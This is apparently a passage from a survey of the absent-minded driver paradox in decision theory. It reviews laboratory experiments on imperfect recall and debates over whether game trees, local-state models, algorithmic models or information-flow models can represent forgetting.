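Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2002) tested Gilboa's version. They paired subjects who shared the same payoff, assigned one to each exit, and had them choose without knowing which exit was theirs or whether their partner had already acted. When the pairs changed from round to round, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both partners randomise. When the same two people stayed together, they settled into the unequal equilibrium, with one exiting and the other continuing. Pairs can therefore learn an arrangement that the driver cannot use. Huck and Müller did not ask their subjects for a plan, so they could not test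 for a conflict between plan and action. Because the experiment replaces one driver with two people, a subject may also exit less often out of concern for the partner's money.

In *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, Deck and Sarangi (2006) tried to make individual drivers really forget. They gave 54 University of Arkansas students handheld computers in busy places such as the student union, and showed them a road map every five seconds. In that time the students had to choose "exit" or "stay" and also match a letter for ten cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice. The first choice counted at the first exit and the second choice at the second. The overload worked, because in a memory test afterwards the students correctly sorted an average of 7.53 of 14 maps into old and new, when guessing would have given 7.

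On a map with payoffs of $1, $5 and $2 (the driver's payoffs plus one), 65% of the students took the first exit, which paid the least. Later, with no time limit, they programmed a car for the same map, and 54% programmed it to stay on the road after taking the first exit themselves. On a similar map with payoffs of $2, $5 and $3, the figure was 57%.

These numbers overstate the conflict, because the programmed car had to do the same thing at both exits, so no available program allowed a driver to choose "exit" at one appearance of the map and "stay" at the other. The best random rule for the first map is to continue with probability 2/3, so even a perfectly consistent driver would take the first exit a third of the time, though 65% is far more than that. The result is harder to explain on a map with payoffs of $2, $5 and $4, where a driver who is equally likely to be at either exit has no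 reason to leave the road. On that map 64% took the first exit, which Deck and Sarangi themselves call perplexing. When every payoff was a dollar lower, only 36% did.

In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) corrected the comparison by letting people randomise at both stages. In Jena, 144 students filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it at each junction. In the planning phase, one urn served for both junctions. In the action phase, the students saw each map twice, among 144 decisions in all, and filled a new urn each time. They had no time limit, so the results were not due to haste.

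For all ten sets of payoffs that produce the driver's conflict, in all four versions of the experiment, the students put in fewer "continue" balls during the action phase than they had planned, and 37 of the 40 differences were statistically significant. In two versions, the first urn always counted at the first junction, and the students' probability of continuing was 69.0% of what they had planned. In the other two, the computer randomly matched urns to junctions, so memory could not help, and the figure was 85.1%. One set of payoffs was the driver's own multiplied by ten. For that set, in the two versions with the fixed order, the students planned to continue with a probability of 77% or 78%, above the best rule of 2/3, but continued with a probability of only 53% or 44%.

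Unlike the driver in the original puzzle, the students met every map twice, even if they had exited the first time, so each visit was equally likely to be the first or the second. The plan still passes the single-junction test, but exiting more often than planned is still better by Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. The students' behaviour therefore moved in the direction of that calculation, though it is doubtful that they were making it. In half of the sessions, Levati and colleagues asked them to guess which junction they were at. Because the order was random, they could guess no better than chance, yet students who guessed "second" were about 11 percentage points less likely to continue than those who guessed "first".

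The students showed the same habit even where the theory predicts no conflict. With payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, exiting at once is best, yet the students gave continuing a probability of 2% in the planning phase and 23% in the action phase. Continuing makes sense only for someone who believes he is at the second junction, where it yields 30 instead of 10. Levati and colleagues suspect that the students sometimes acted as if they knew where they were.

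## Whether a game tree can represent forgetting

Piccione and Rubinstein explain in their reply that they meant their paper to be mainly about how to interpret the extensive form, not about the driver. They suspect that the example provoked a strong reaction partly because so many game theorists believe a tree can express any strategic situation. In their view, the driver's tree fits several different situations, and what he should do depends on which of them he is in.

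### What the tree leaves open

They list four matters that the usual reading of a tree does not settle:

- which decisions the driver can make, and whether he can choose when to make them
- whether he plans at the bar or decides only when he has to act
- whether he can change his rule on the road and, if so, whether he can change it again
- whether he has a random device

Later in the reply they add "strategy recall", meaning whether he remembers the rule he has been following.

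With perfect recall, the best plan is still the best at every point a person reaches, so he neither gains nor loses by deciding later or by being free to revise. A random device does not help either, by Isbell's result. Forgetting the plan does no harm, because he remembers his own moves. His beliefs therefore do not depend on the rule that produced those moves, and he can work out the best continuation again.

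Forgetting can make these questions matter even without absent-mindedness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, chance sends someone left or right, and he sees which. He can then stop or go on. If he goes on, he forgets which side he is on and must choose between two actions, L and R. *From rules to runs*, a 2015 paper on imperfect information, gives 3 as the average payoff of the best plan. The payoffs below match that figure if the two sides are equally likely.

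| Side | Stop | Go on, then L | Go on, then R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop on the left, and to go on and choose R on the right. But when he sees that he is on the left, he would rather go on and choose L, to get 3 instead of 2. If he could do that on the left and keep to the plan on the right, he would average 3.5, as *From rules to runs* also calculates. That depends on whether he will remember, at the last choice, that he changed his mind, which the tree does not show.

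Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan cannot conflict with later revision if two conditions hold. The person must not be absent-minded, and whenever he cannot tell apart two situations that a chance move separated, he must have passed through the same information sets on the way to both. Forgetting his own earlier choice therefore need not cause a conflict, but forgetting the outcome of a chance move can.

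### Gilboa's redrawn tree

Gilboa argues that decision problems "can and should" be formulated so that no path passes through the same information set twice. In his view, this follows from classical decision theory, and the paradox arises because the model violates some of that theory's basic, often unstated, assumptions.

The driver's tree can be redrawn to start with a chance move that decides which of Gilboa's two agents, A or B, will be at the first junction. A's information set then contains the point where A comes first and the point where B came first and continued. These points are on different branches, so no path passes through both. The same is true of B's set.

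Lipman considers this essentially the same argument as Aumann, Hart and Perry's, but finds that Gilboa's form of it very clearly resolves Grove and Halpern's puzzle, in which the trip becomes more valuable when the driver reaches a junction. Suppose both agents continue with probability 2/3. A comes first on half the trips, and on the other half gets a turn only if B continues, so A acts on 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 of all trips. The remaining sixth all end in the disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. Getting a turn rules these trips out, so the value of the trip rises from 4/3 to 4/3 ÷ 5/6 = 8/5. A's probability of having come first is 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 3/5. Both figures are the same as the driver's, but here they come from applying Bayes' rule in the ordinary way.

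The driver, however, was certain to reach a junction, so reaching one gives him no such news. Piccione and Rubinstein say that a game can describe a situation physically or as the players perceive it, and they think Gilboa's two-agent game does neither. The redrawn tree shows that a closely related problem has the same numbers and no paradox. This supports the claim that the driver's problem can be modelled this way better than it supports the claim that it should be.

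Some evidence suggests that absent-mindedness is an awkward case for trees in general. Game theorists commonly identify each point in a tree with the sequence of actions leading to it. Streufert (2012), in *Specifying Nodes as Sets of Actions*, finds that the set of actions, without their order, would work just as well, except that it rules out absent-minded agents. The driver reaches the second junction by continuing once and the motel by continuing twice, but both sequences contain only the action "continue", so as sets they are identical and the two points would become one.

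### Halpern's record of the strategy in use

Joseph Halpern still assumes that the agent forgets, but he changes how the model represents the agent's information. In his 1997 paper, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, he observed that an agent may be able to distinguish two points in the same information set. He later asked, in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, what entitles a modeller to draw an ellipse around two points.

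His alternative comes from computer science. At each moment, the agent has a local state containing all the information he can access. A poker player's local state might include his cards, the bets he remembers and what he knows about the other players' strategies. A separate environment state records what has actually happened, such as the moves so far. If the agent's local state is the same at two moments, he cannot tell them apart and must behave the same way at both. The modeller need not draw information sets, because they follow from the local states.

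A local state can also include the strategy in use, and changing strategy then counts as a move. In the left-or-right example, if the person switches strategies only on the left and always knows his current strategy, he can tell at the last choice which side he came from. He has then simulated perfect recall, and it was a mistake to put the two points in the same ellipse. If he cannot switch, the best he can do is 3. Halpern concludes that there is no time inconsistency once the modeller specifies whether the player can switch and whether he keeps track of his strategy.

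The same reasoning applies to the driver. Suppose he sets out with the stored rule "continue" and changes it to "exit" as he passes a junction. He then gets home every time, but only because the stored rule now records that he has already passed a junction. If a change of mind leaves no record, his local state is the same at both junctions, so he makes the same changes at both. He is then choosing a rule for the whole trip, as in Wei Dai's approach, and he keeps to the plan.

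This approach has a drawback because the usual definitions of equilibrium rely on the tree to represent both the game and the players' information, as Halpern and Moses point out in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*. They instead use a program in which a player's actions depend explicitly on what he knows.

### Binmore's call for algorithmic models

Lipman objects to the assumption that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall perceives his situation. Piccione and Rubinstein fully agree. They are not surprised that specific assumptions make the paradox disappear, but they note that different scholars add different ones. They think decision theory and game theory cannot give sharp answers to problems like the driver's.

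Aumann and colleagues complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it would also be quite a feat to produce a barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves. The comparison may not help them, because such a barber cannot exist. If the driver is like the barber, the description of the driver contains a contradiction, and we should look for the assumption that causes it.

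They end their reply by agreeing with Binmore that the right way to proceed will stay mysterious without "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". The 1996 note is the only work of his that they cite. An algorithm is a complete list of steps, so a player modelled as one has only the abilities the modeller states. For the driver, the model would have to specify what the program can read at a junction, what it can store, whether it can overwrite its own rule, when it draws a random number, and what it assumes about its own behaviour at the other junction.

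The four programs below are this report's illustration, not Binmore's. In the first three, the driver leaves the bar with p = 2/3. The second and third use Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for the best revision, (4 − 3p)/6.

| What the program does at a junction | Probability of continuing at the first and second junction | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the rule from the bar | 2/3 and 2/3 | 4/3 |
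| Revises the rule, but does not save the revision | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| Revises the rule and saves the revision | 1/3 and 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Starts with "continue", then saves "exit" | 1 and 0 | 4 |

The third program does worst because it revises twice. At the second junction it reads the saved 1/3 and changes it to 1/2. The program could have used the 1/3 to identify the second junction, but it only puts the number into the formula.

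The roads and payoffs are the same in every row. A strategy in the driver's original tree can match only the first two rows, where he behaves the same way at both junctions, and we cannot tell from it whether he deliberated there. Lipman, and Piccione and Rubinstein, are therefore right that the tree fits more than one kind of driver. Once somebody has written out the program, its expected payoff can be calculated. But it is still an open question which program is a good model of a forgetful person, and Binmore thought this was the missing part.

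Some models of this kind already existed. Piccione and Rubinstein mention the literature on machines that play repeated games, which one can read as a study of imperfect recall in which players face a penalty for telling histories apart.

### An organisation in place of a driver

Levati and colleagues credit Binmore's note, and Isbell before it, with an example in which the player with imperfect recall is an organisation. It sets one policy, which different employees carry out without knowing what the others have decided or whether they have decided anything. In Isbell's version, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, the employees all have the same interests. The organisation lacks recall either because it must keep its instructions simple or because its employees have trouble communicating.

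This reading settles several of the tree's ambiguities. Head office makes the plan before anyone acts and gives it to the employees as an instruction, so nobody has to remember choosing it. An employee who departs from the plan changes only her own action. If the plan calls for randomising, each employee can toss her own coin, so the tosses are separate, as the driver's best rule requires.

But it doesn't settle whether the policy can change along the way. If an employee could send a memo to whoever acts next, the recipient would also learn that somebody had already acted. And it doesn't settle what she should expect of her colleagues, who may reason just as she does.

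The cause of the forgetting also matters. An organisation that only wants short instructions could decide that a longer manual is worth the cost, but a longer manual would not help employees who cannot find out what has already happened. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately leave out this trade-off between more memory and its cost. Treating the driver as an organisation also loses part of the original puzzle, because the driver wants to abandon a plan he made himself, while the employee at the junction did not make the plan.

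### Separating the rules from the player's memory

Kuhn described perfect recall as a player being "allowed by the rules of the game" to remember what he knew and chose. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, ask how rules could stop anyone from remembering. They propose that a description of the rules should not depend on the players' personal features, including their memory. An information set violates this principle if it shows what a player has managed to remember.

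Battigalli and Generoso instead describe the flow of information, the messages that players receive as the game proceeds. In a friendly game of chess, the players see each move but nobody reminds them of earlier ones. In a tournament, they can consult a record of all the moves. The two games have different flows of information, even if the players have equally good memories. A separate model then specifies what each player remembers.

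They prove that players with perfect memory always have perfect recall, and that every standard arrangement of information sets, including absent-minded ones, can result from some combination of messages and memory. But different combinations can produce the same arrangement, so one cannot tell from the tree alone what caused the forgetting.

Levati and colleagues mention that two of their mothers take daily pills for blood pressure and often cannot remember whether they have taken that day's pill. A box with a compartment for each day would give them this information without improving their memory. If the driver sees the same sign at both junctions, he could count the signs with a perfect memory, so his absent-mindedness is a fact about him, whereas the ban on marking the dashboard is a rule of the game. Separating the two makes the source of his forgetting clear, but someone still has to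 specify whether he can revise his plan and whether he would remember doing so.

Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, distinguishes between external uncertainty and the results of players' own choices. The paper's model, the stochastic extensive form, replaces the single tree with a forest, and players learn over time which tree they are in. Under this distinction, the driver's uncertainty about his location is not purely external. Rapsch is mainly concerned with games in continuous time, where the usual concepts can stop being well defined, so forgetting is not the only thing that causes problems for the extensive form.

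Others keep the tree and change the definition of equilibrium. The usual kind of equilibrium may not exist in games with imperfect recall, so Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) modify the definitions so that an equilibrium always exists and agrees with the usual one when recall is perfect. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, have players commit to a strategy in advance, but require it to remain optimal even at points that play is not expected to reach. They also consider an interim version.

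*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* specifies the input as the tree, its information sets, the chance probabilities and the payoffs. The player always knows the full structure of the game, even when she does not know where she is in it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines a strategy as assigning probabilities to the actions at each information set, so it allows random devices. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also keep the tree in their 2026 paper, and compute both best plans and equilibria for the action stage. This input does not record whether the player can revise her plan, so the researcher has to decide whether to compute a best plan or an equilibrium.
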